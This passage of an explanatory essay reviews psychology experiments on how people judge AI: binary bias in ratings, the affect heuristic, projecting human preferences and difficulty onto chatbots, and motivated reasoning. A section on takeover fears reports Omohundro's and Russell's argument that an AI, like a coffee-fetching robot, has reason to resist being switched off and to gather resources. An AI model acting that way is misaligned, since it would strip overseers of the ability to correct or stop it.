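| Rating on the chart | Worth in the first experiment | Worth in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.2 stars | 0.3 stars |
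| 2 stars | 2.1 stars | 2.5 stars |
| 3 stars | 4.6 stars | 4.3 stars |
| 4 stars | 4.1 stars | 4.6 stars |
| 5 stars | 4.8 stars | 4.7 stars |

People seem to put three, four and five stars in a single bin, because they treated them as roughly equivalent. (In the first experiment a three appears to be worth more than a four, but the margin of error is wide enough for this to be chance.) The bottom of the scale fits less well. Ones and twos should have had similar effects if they shared a bin, but a two-star rating counted at about face value and a one-star rating counted for almost nothing. Ocean suggests that people may use three bins, or divide the scale at two stars rather than at three.

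People therefore did notice strength when the evidence was very bad. Ocean connects this to negativity bias, the tendency for bad things to affect people more than good ones. One of the ten products was a book on parenting with 48 ratings and an average of 4.3 stars. Ocean's estimates imply that the book would need eight or nine new five-star ratings to recover from a single new one-star rating. Even someone who averaged the ratings perfectly would need five of them, because another five-star rating adds little to an average that is already high. Only the remaining three or four reflect the extra weight people gave to bad news.

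In the second experiment, Ocean showed about half of the participants news stories about fake reviews before they began. The warning made almost no difference to their judgements, though fake reviews are most likely to be extreme.

The dividing point also depended on what people were judging. In the first experiment, people treated a two-star rating of an electronic device as worth about 1.3 stars, and a two-star rating of a hotel, book or restaurant as worth about 4.1. Ocean suspects that people blame a mildly bad hotel review on the reviewer's tastes, but a mildly bad laptop review on the laptop.

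*Binary Binning* (2026) found yet another dividing line between good and bad ratings. It compared five-star ratings with simpler ones that record only whether each customer's opinion was positive or negative. People thought a product was equally good on both scales only when the simpler version counted fours and fives as positive and everything else, including threes, as negative. In Ocean's earlier experiments, a three had been nearly as good as a five. Those experiments used a different task, inferring the value of each rating from people's reactions to charts rather than comparing two ways of displaying ratings. Still, the disagreement makes it unsafe to assume that people divide evidence at the middle of a scale.

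The position of a category boundary can affect people's choices even when they see all the numbers. If a menu sorts dishes into "high" and "low" calorie, moving the boundary can change a dish's category without changing its calories. *The Categorization of Continuous Attributes* (2024), from the University of Chicago, reports that moving boundaries in this way shifts people's preferences between two options. Anyone who sorts evidence for other people may therefore influence their conclusions, even if every item is accurate.

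### Dichotomous thinking as a trait

The experiments on the binary bias look for an error that most people make. Dichotomous thinking, by contrast, is a trait, and psychologists measure it with the Dichotomous Thinking Inventory, a questionnaire of 15 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). It has three subscales:

- Preference for dichotomy is the feeling that things are clearer or more comfortable when they divide into two.
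- Dichotomous belief is the view that complicated matters really do fall into two distinct kinds.
- Profit-and-loss thinking is the habit of sorting things by whether they bring an advantage or a disadvantage.

People with high scores also tend to dislike uncertainty. Suzuki and Hirai (2023), in *Autistic traits associated with dichotomic thinking mediated by intolerance of uncertainty*, gave the inventory to 151 students and 500 other adults in Japan. They mainly studied autistic traits, but they also measured intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to react badly to unknown or unexpected events. One part of that measure covers anxiety about the future, and the other covers how far uncertainty stops a person from acting. Among the 500 adults, the correlations between these two parts and the inventory's three subscales ranged from 0.37 to 0.50. The link is substantial, but even at 0.50 one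 score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other, so many people could dislike uncertainty and still think in shades of grey. Most of the correlations were weaker among the students, and the lowest was 0.19.

This result may be relevant to AI because people with a strong intolerance of uncertainty, as Suzuki and Hirai describe them, find it unacceptable that a bad event might happen at all, however small its probability. Such a person may find it hard to live with the thought that AI has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and may feel better after deciding either that the danger is imaginary or that disaster is certain. Suzuki and Hirai discuss a similar theory, that people settle on a definite answer to escape the discomfort of not knowing. Their data fit the theory but can't confirm it, because everyone filled in the questionnaires only once. A habit of thinking in two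 categories might equally make uncertainty unpleasant, or some third trait might cause both.

The inventory asks people to describe their own preferences and beliefs, so a score on it is not a measure of the binary bias. Two people could have very different scores and yet be equally good at summarising ten numbers. If every participant in an experiment treated strong evidence exactly like weak evidence, the experiment would find a large bias, but no questionnaire could predict who had more of it because the participants would not differ. Suzuki and Hirai did not ask anyone to weigh evidence, so their study cannot show whether high scorers have a stronger binary bias.

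The distinction matters in arguments about AI, where each side sometimes accuses the other of thinking in black and white. A critic who means that her opponents have a trait needs to show that they score higher on it than other people, while a critic who means the binary bias should expect to have it herself. People on either side could think this way, since someone who likes clear categories can classify AI as "doom" as easily as "hype".

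### Risk and benefit as one feeling

People with the binary bias lose track of how strong each piece of evidence is. The affect heuristic, in which people judge a technology by whether it feels good or bad, instead makes it harder for them to separate how dangerous the technology is from how useful it is. When psychologists ask people to rate technologies, the ones people consider riskier are usually the ones they consider less beneficial. Yet technologies that are both useful and dangerous should be fairly common, because people tend to abandon dangerous ones that have no use.

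This pattern might arise simply because people have read more about the technologies that are both harmful and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, in which participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the benefits or the risks as high or low, and did not discuss the other. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimates of the risk, and people who read that the risks were high tended to lower their estimates of the benefits.

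In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues made some people give their ratings under time pressure. The inverse relation between risk and benefit was stronger in those ratings. We would expect this if people start from an overall feeling and adjust it only when they have time to think about the details.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on information with larger samples and a stricter analysis. They again found a strong inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit but, unlike in the original, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it was riskier. If AI works the same way, an enthusiastic account of its uses in medicine could make people less worried about losing control of it, but calling it useless would not make them more worried. This is only a guess, because the technologies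 tested, such as nuclear power and food preservatives, are much older and more familiar than advanced AI.

These results are also harder to classify as errors than those on the binary bias. Fisher and Keil could calculate the average that people should have reported, but Finucane's participants had no correct figure for the risk of natural gas. News about benefits may also contain some real information about risk. Readers might reason that governments and companies will spend more on the safety of a technology they value, or that an honest author would have mentioned any serious danger. The experiments show that information about benefits can change how risky a technology seems, but not how much of that change is unreasonable.

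Researchers have since looked for the same inverse relation in surveys of attitudes to AI. Surveys can show whether people who expect more benefit from AI also fear it less, but not whether a feeling caused both answers. To test that, researchers would have to repeat Finucane's design with texts about AI, giving some people information only about its benefits and then asking everyone about its risks.

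### Testing the binary bias on evidence about AI

Fisher and Keil found the same bias in so many settings that it would be surprising if it did not affect how people summarise evidence about AI at all. But this is an inference, because the experiments on medicines, menus and star ratings do not show how people treat evidence about AI.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would show two groups of people ten expert ratings of an AI system. The average rating would be the same for both groups, but the first would see more favourable ratings than unfavourable ones, and the second would see more unfavourable ones. If the first group was more confident in the system, the split between favourable and unfavourable ratings would have influenced people more than it should. The researchers would not need to know how dangerous the system really was, because the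 correct answer would be the average of the ratings.

The researchers would have to allow for what people already believe. Someone who distrusts AI companies may discount a glowing rating because she thinks a company paid for it, and she could then appear not to have noticed how strong the rating was. To check for this, the researchers could show other participants the same numbers for a medicine instead of an AI system. If both groups neglected strength equally, their opinions about AI would probably not be the cause.

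Real evidence about AI also lacks the common scale that ratings have. It includes results from safety tests, records of accidents and arguments about machines that do not exist yet. A rating of −4 is four times as far from neutral as a rating of −1, but nobody can make that kind of comparison between an argument that advanced AI will seek power and a report that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. People may well sort such evidence into "worrying" and "reassuring" and then count the items, but without an agreed measure of their strength it is hard to prove that the resulting impression is wrong.

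Even with numbers on a common scale, the direction of the error would depend on where people drew the line. Suppose six experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and four put it at 40%, for an average of 17.2%. A reader who asks whether each expert thinks catastrophe is more likely than not will count ten "no" answers and may stop worrying. A reader who treats anything above 1% as a serious danger will count ten "yes" answers and may become more alarmed than any of the experts. A reader who draws the line at 10% will count six reassuring forecasts and four worrying ones, and may conclude that things are probably fine. Ocean's results for laptops and hotels suggest that we cannot guess where people will draw the line, so researchers would have to measure it before predicting whether the binary bias makes people too calm about AI or too afraid of it.

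## Experiments on projecting human minds onto AI

Researchers have tested for projection directly in judgements about AI, but have not yet done so for the binary bias. Their experiments build on older studies of how people judge one another, which started a long debate about whether projection is a mistake.

### The false consensus effect

In *The "false consensus effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked students at Stanford University to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed thought, on average, that about 62% of other students would agree too. Students who refused thought that only about 33% would. Both groups were estimating the same number, so at least one was wrong. This tendency for people to think a choice is more common if they would make it themselves is called the false consensus effect.

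The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in *Statistical criteria for establishing a truly false consensus effect* (1989) that a person's own choice is evidence about other people. Suppose a student has no idea how many others would wear the board, and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she then learns that *k* out of *n* randomly chosen students agreed, Bayes' rule gives

expected share who agree = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

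If she knows only her own choice, *n* is 1, and she should expect two thirds of students to agree if she agreed, and one third if she refused. The Stanford students' estimates were close to these figures.

In Dawes's view, people err only if they give their own choice more weight than they would give a stranger's. Krueger and Clement found in *The truly false consensus effect* (1994) that people do this, and that they keep relying on their own answers even after learning how others answered. Projection between people therefore seems partly sensible and partly excessive.

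Dawes's defence is weaker when people judge AI because, unlike a student judging other students, they don't belong to the group they are judging. But language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing, so a person's own choice may still be a clue to what a chatbot would choose. How good a clue it is depends on how closely the chatbot resembles people.

### Predicting an AI's choices

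In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, the economists He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) describe an experiment with 300 Americans recruited online in January 2025. Participants first made nine choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing, and games against other players, all for small amounts of real money. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when deciding for a busy user. They could read the chatbot's instructions, and each prediction within 10% of the right answer earned them ten cents. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants did not know this.

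He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of projection. Anthropomorphic projection means expecting AI to choose as people do on average, and self-projection means expecting it to choose as one would oneself. In their model, a person's prediction is

prediction = H + r × (A − H) + ρ × (own choice − H)

where H is the average human choice and A is the AI's choice. Everyone predicts correctly if r is 1 and ρ (rho) is 0. If r is 0, the average prediction is simply the average human choice, so a low r means strong anthropomorphic projection. A high ρ means strong self-projection.

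Suppose people would give a stranger 40 tokens on average, the AI would give 70, and people predict on average that the AI will give 49. The average prediction is 9 tokens above the human average, and the AI's choice is 30 above it, so r = 9 ÷ 30 = 0.3. ρ describes how people's predictions vary with what they would give themselves. If ρ is 0.4, someone who would give 60 tokens predicts that the AI will give 49 + 0.4 × 20 = 57, while someone who would give 20 predicts 41.

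The table shows six of the nine problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the guessing game, the winner is the player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average guess.

| Problem | Average human choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
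| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
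| Number chosen from 0 to 100 in the guessing game | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Across all nine problems, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and ρ from 0.15 to 0.49, so both kinds of projection were substantial. They may be slightly stronger than these figures indicate. He and colleagues calculate r from distances alone, ignoring direction, which makes people's predictions for the first bet in the table look more accurate than they were. GPT-4o bet much less than people did, but participants expected it to bet slightly more. Careless answers also lower the measured ρ. When He and colleagues corrected for this in the six problems where they could, ρ rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

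He and colleagues tested whether participants were simply remembering their own choices and repeating them as predictions. They included a tenth problem, about sharing 200 tokens, in which participants predicted the AI's choice without first making their own. People who had been generous in the other sharing problems expected the AI to be generous in this one too, while participants' choices about bets were much less closely related to their predictions. Participants therefore seem to have projected a trait, such as generosity, as well as particular answers.

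Participants overestimated how much GPT-4o resembled people. They expected it to be less generous than it was in the sharing problems and far more cooperative than it was in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Experience with AI and projection onto other people

He and colleagues found no clear sign that experience with AI reduces self-projection. People who used AI on at least two days a week had a slightly lower ρ than others, but the difference could be due to chance. The data do not rule out a reduction of up to 0.16, a sizeable part of a typical ρ of about 0.4. People with paid subscriptions projected as much as everyone else, and neither frequent users nor subscribers predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately. Everyday uses such as writing emails probably give people little feedback on how a chatbot would divide money with a stranger.

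In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead. Self-projection onto AI was on average 0.87 times as strong as projection onto people, ranging from 0.63 to 1.24 across the nine problems. Participants therefore seem to have predicted the choices of AI and people in much the same way, but their predictions about people were far more accurate. The new participants gave a stranger 20 tokens out of 100 on average and predicted that others would give 24. Participants in the original experiment predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49.

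However, self-projection onto AI is not necessarily irrational. Someone who believes that chatbots imitate people, and is unsure what most people would do, could reasonably use her own choice as evidence, as Dawes argued. The experiment shows that this evidence misleads people about GPT-4o, but they may have had no better evidence.

The right answers also depended on the model. When He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models, the number of tokens out of 100 that each gave to a stranger ranged from 0 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to 89 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even so, in 31 of the 36 combinations of model and problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to the model's choice.

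All four models are now old, and He and colleagues accept that newer ones may behave more as people expect, which would reduce the errors from anthropomorphic projection. They expect self-projection to last longer. If people with different preferences predict the same AI's response, and each leans towards their own choice, their predictions will still differ however much the AI improves. Even an AI that adapts to its user may not solve the problem, because people's tastes change with circumstances that the AI cannot observe.

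### How a better AI could leave users worse off

People who overestimate how closely an AI shares their preferences will let it make too many decisions for them. He and colleagues show mathematically that, as a result, improving the AI can harm its users.

Suppose a user's loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best decision for her. If she picks a standard option without studying the problem, she loses 100 points on average. An AI always misses the best decision by 22, but because her r is 0.5, she expects it to miss by only 11. She does not delegate, because she expects to lose 11² = 121 points by doing so, more than the 100 she would lose on average with the standard option.

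The developers then improve the AI so that it misses by 18. She now expects it to miss by 9, for a loss of 81 points, and delegates the decision to it unless she can study the problem herself for a smaller loss. Her actual loss from delegating is 18² = 324 points, more than three times her loss under the standard option. A user who judged the AI accurately would have avoided both versions.

This result comes from a simplified model, and participants in the experiment could not delegate decisions. The result does show that evidence of progress in making AI safer could harm people who already trust AI too much, if it leads them to rely on AI before it is good enough.

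### Judging AI by what people find difficult

People can also project onto AI their own sense of which tasks are difficult. If a person fails at simple addition, we reasonably doubt that she can do calculus. The same inference may be wrong for an AI, which can pass a business-school exam and still miscount the letters in a word. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people still make this inference about AI.

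Researchers collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests and measured the difficulty of each by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It failed on roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard, so human difficulty did not predict its performance.

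Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 to do the same for a randomly chosen person. For every 10 percentage points by which a problem was harder for people, estimates fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and almost 7 for a person. Because participants used human difficulty as a guide to ChatGPT's performance, they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

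Each participant estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised the estimate. ChatGPT's failures lowered estimates more when the failed problem was easy for humans, and its successes raised them more when the solved problem was hard for humans. The reported effects imply that a success on one of the hardest problems should have raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, so success on a hard problem could mislead people at least as much as failure on an easy one.

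In a further experiment, participants decided whether people or an AI should solve two sets of problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Participants first practised on 60 problems, choosing who should solve each one and seeing whether it was solved correctly.

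Half of the participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. The other half worked with a "black box" that had no human features. Afterwards, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group. Giving Morgan both sets was only slightly worse than the best policy, solving about 13 of 20 problems on average instead of about 14.

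These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but did not make them more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

### A chatbot for parents

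Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection on parents and expectant parents, using real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that humans have checked. Its answers are therefore usually sound, but they sometimes address a different question from the one asked.

Some of these mistakes look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about brands of baby food, but the first mistake is understandable and few people would make the second. To compare mistakes that were equally unhelpful but differed in how reasonable they seemed, Dreyfuss and Raux had other parents rate the answers.

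905 parents and expectant parents each read three helpful answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two unhelpful ones. Half of them saw reasonable mistakes and half saw unreasonable ones. The unreasonable mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles. Dewey was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) used the chatbot. Because these numbers are so small, the evidence for a lasting effect on behaviour is weak.

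Whether these parents were wrong to lose trust is debatable. A bizarre answer from a person would suggest confusion or incompetence, but one from Dewey mostly reflects how it matches texts. The parents, however, had little information about how Dewey worked. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error, since assuming that AI resembles people may be the best starting point for someone who knows little about it.

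They do not claim that difficulty for humans is always unrelated to difficulty for AI, and they note that their mathematics results come from an old model. But they expect the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI to persist, and researchers were still reporting it for the best models of early 2025.

### Errors on easy tasks and willingness to pay

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found much less sign of projection when they measured what people would pay to use an AI. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

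People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference small enough to be chance, although the simple errors should have put people off more. Simple errors did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more. They also lowered the bids of people who rarely read or watched anything about AI, but only when the tool had made five errors.

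The effect may have been weak because the pattern was easy to see. Participants watched the tool work through the diagrams in order of difficulty, or in reverse, so they could learn where it failed without relying on assumptions about people. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may not mind an AI with unusual weaknesses if they can tell what the weaknesses are.

### Generalising from one task to another

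In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use an AI's answer to one question to judge whether it could answer others. They collected 18,972 examples of such judgements, covering 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not revise their estimate. People seem to generalise only between subjects they see as related.

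These generalisations can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who tests both may give the weaker model only arithmetic questions, and it will get them all right. She may conclude that the stronger model can do all mathematics, and if she gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it will get a third wrong.

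Vafa and colleagues used their data to predict which questions people would give to various real models. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better on those questions. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident about them after seeing a few good answers. Vafa and colleagues calculated these results from people's stated beliefs and did not observe what users did.

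### When people do not treat AI like a person

Other experiments show that projection onto AI has limits. In *The human black-box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked people to rate how well they understood how a human or an algorithm reaches a decision, such as a medical diagnosis, then to explain the process and rate their understanding again. Ratings fell further when the decision-maker was human, which suggests that people had overestimated their understanding of human decisions more. Bonezzi and colleagues conclude that people project their own sense of how a decision works onto other people more than onto algorithms.

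This is compatible with the results of He and colleagues, who studied preferences rather than understanding. A person might expect a chatbot to share her attitude to risk and still feel that she has no idea how it works.

People also hold beliefs about AI that they do not hold about other people. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected help from AI to speed up 18 of 24 tasks, but help from a highly intelligent person to speed up only 5. They overestimated how much time AI would save. If they had imagined the AI as a clever human assistant, they would have expected it to speed up far fewer tasks.

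### Whether fear of an AI takeover is projection

Some sceptics think that the fear of AI seizing power is itself projection. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear this confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He says humans have both because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, but engineers could build a system with intelligence but not that desire. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun make a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019).

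This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that a clever machine must be ambitious. But the usual argument for worrying about a takeover, which Steve Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. This argument does not rely on a desire to dominate. Stuart Russell's example in *Human Compatible* (2019) is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

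The disagreement is about whether advanced AI will pursue goals so persistently, and whether engineers can limit what it does to achieve them. LeCun thinks engineers can. Experts who see AI as a tool find the argument less convincing than experts who see it as an agent do. The psychology of people who worry about AI cannot settle these questions, because they are about machines.

Optimists can also project human traits onto AI. Pinker finds it implausible that an AI could be brilliant enough to take over the world yet foolish enough to ruin it by misunderstanding an instruction. Critics reply that such an AI might understand what people meant and not care. We expect a capable human assistant to respect our wishes partly because she shares many of our values, and Yudkowsky has long warned against assuming that an AI would share them. Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation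 supports this warning, because an intelligent system that need not want power also need not want what is good for us.

The experiments give some support to the idea that people expect AI to be more like them than it is. However, none of them measured beliefs about catastrophe, and dividing tokens with a stranger is very different from seizing power. The experiments also do not show whether projection would make people more or less worried about catastrophe, since people may expect AI to be decent or to crave power depending on how they see other humans.

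Judging AI by which tasks humans find hard could also lead people to underestimate or overestimate its risks. Someone who sees a chatbot fail at a child's puzzle may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, although a system with a few strong abilities could do great harm despite many weak ones. People may also see a chatbot solve a problem that defeats most experts and assume that it can do everything else, including escape human control.

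Researchers could test Pinker's explanation by adapting the design of He and colleagues. They would measure how much each participant wants power over others, then ask the participant how likely an advanced AI is to seek power over people. If the people who most wanted power also gave the highest estimates, self-projection would be a plausible source of the fear. Without that link, people might still be projecting their idea of human nature in general, which researchers would have to measure separately.

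## Experiments on motivated judgement, and how to tell it from honest disagreement

Motivated reasoning begins with a wish, whereas someone can wrongly expect a chatbot to share her tastes without wanting it to. Each side in the dispute over AI accuses the other of motivated reasoning. Psychologists have good evidence that wishes affect judgement, but showing that a wish explains a particular disagreement is much harder, because people who want different things usually also know different things and trust different sources.

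### How a wish affects reasoning

In the 1970s, critics argued that the results of every experiment on wishful reasoning could be explained without motivation. A student who blames a bad mark on an unfair exam may be protecting his pride, but if he did well in all his earlier exams, an unfair exam is also a reasonable guess. The psychologist Ziva Kunda thought the dispute had lasted because researchers had not worked out how a wish could change a belief. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer.

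In her account, people with a directional goal still try to be reasonable. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They don't notice that wanting the conclusion has influenced how they built the case.

Wanting to believe something affects which evidence people look for. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, and then think of reasons why her personality suits academic work. The wish also affects how hard people check the evidence. Kunda describes an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one concluding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. People on each side were more critical of the study they disagreed with, and gave respectable reasons such as a small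 sample or a missing control.

A wish can also affect when people stop looking. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski proposed that people go through much the same steps but "freeze" at different points, depending on the conclusion they want. Kunda thought that wishes could also lead people straight to different rules. In one of her examples, people estimate the chance that a car was green. They usually ignore how common green cars are, an error called base rate neglect. When experimenters asked people to answer as if they were the lawyer for the green car company, they took the base rate into account and gave much lower estimates when it was low. The partisan role seems to have led them to a sound rule that neutral people overlook, though Kunda notes that they may just have thought harder.

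Even motivated people can't believe whatever they like. When Sherman and Kunda asked people to assess a study of caffeine and disease, those with a reason to dislike its conclusion rated its methods as weaker than others did, but they still recognised which parts were strong. If people judge arguments about AI the same way, an engineer who wants her work to be safe may find a good argument that it is dangerous less convincing than her neighbour does, but she is unlikely to find it worthless.

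Wanting the right answer doesn't remove every bias. People who expect to justify their judgements to others tend to think more carefully, which weakens several biases. But Kunda reports that this extra care does little against the availability shortcut, because people need to know a better method before they can switch to it. In one experiment, thinking harder even made people pay more attention to irrelevant details.

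### Comfort, material interest and group loyalty

A wish for comfort may bias people's judgement. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Among men, consumption made no such difference, although the men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand. The same wish could make people complacent about AI if they can't bear to think about extinction, or gloomy if they take pride in facing facts that others avoid.

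Material interest can also bias judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same case materials, predicted what a judge would award, and tried to settle. When people learned their role before reading, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. A stake therefore seems to bias people largely while they are taking in the evidence. By analogy, an engineer who studied the arguments about AI risk before joining an AI company may judge them more fairly than one who first encountered them as an employee.

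Group loyalty can influence people who have nothing to gain financially. Someone whose friends or party all hold one view of AI may suffer socially if she changes her mind, while her private opinion has almost no effect on what happens to AI.

These motives often occur together, and removing one leaves the others in place. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer had an employer to protect, but he still had a reputation and colleagues whose opinions mattered to him.

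### The nanotechnology experiment

The closest precedent for studying how people judge AI is an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In a sample of about 1,500 Americans in December 2006, just over half had heard nothing about it. Among those who had heard at least some, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. Many researchers concluded that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned more about it.

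Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this by giving about 350 other people two extra paragraphs. One described benefits, such as lighter materials and new treatments for disease. The other described possible harms, such as invisible monitoring devices and damage to health from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated on a four-point scale whether the risks or the benefits would be greater.

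Kahan and colleagues had also measured people's cultural outlook with 30 questions. Hierarchical people are more comfortable than egalitarian people with differences of rank and authority. Individualists prefer to leave matters to markets and private choice, while communitarians put more weight on the needs of the group. The table shows the average answers. Higher numbers mean a more favourable view of nanotechnology.

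| Outlook | Without the paragraphs | With the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The paragraphs barely changed the overall average, which was 2.66 without them and 2.65 with them, but they moved hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians apart. Among people who had not read the paragraphs, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable, by 0.08 points. Among people who had read them, hierarchical individualists were more favourable, by 0.24 points.

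As Kahan says in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new inventions first, so the earlier surveys had confused cause with effect. The 2006 data support this, because people familiar with nanotechnology also worried less about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that.

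The experiment, later published in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, is weaker evidence of biased reasoning than it first appears. The largest shifts were 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and the 350 readers fell into four types, averaging fewer than 90 people each. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a result in the predicted direction to reach significance.

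Whether risks "outweigh" benefits also depends partly on what a person values. Someone who cares most about privacy and someone who cares more about cheap energy could read the two paragraphs, believe every word, and still honestly disagree. A question that asks only for the probability of an AI catastrophe leaves less room for values, if everyone means the same thing by "catastrophe".

### Numeracy and political bias

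Kahan came to suspect that if group loyalty distorts reasoning, people who reason well are more vulnerable to it than others. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed people the results of an invented trial of a skin cream and asked whether the cream made a rash better or worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
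| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream, since 107 out of 128 (84%) improved without it and 223 out of 298 (75%) improved with it. Most people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. People who scored well on a test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, were more likely to get the right answer.

Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as results from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. They were more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. The gap between left-wing and right-wing participants was widest among the most numerate, which Kahan and colleagues took as a sign that these people used their skill selectively. They could accept a welcome first impression without checking it, but had a reason to do the calculation when their first impression was unwelcome.

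This second finding has not held up well. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, again found motivated reasoning but did not find more of it among numerate people. A reply by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether this was a convincing replication and pointed out that each participant in the original study had seen only one version of the problem. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which fixed its method in advance, did not find the effect either. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it as one of four failed replications, and adds a later one, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023). Stagnaro and colleagues took the complaints about earlier replications into account, used a large, representative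 American sample, and still found no link.

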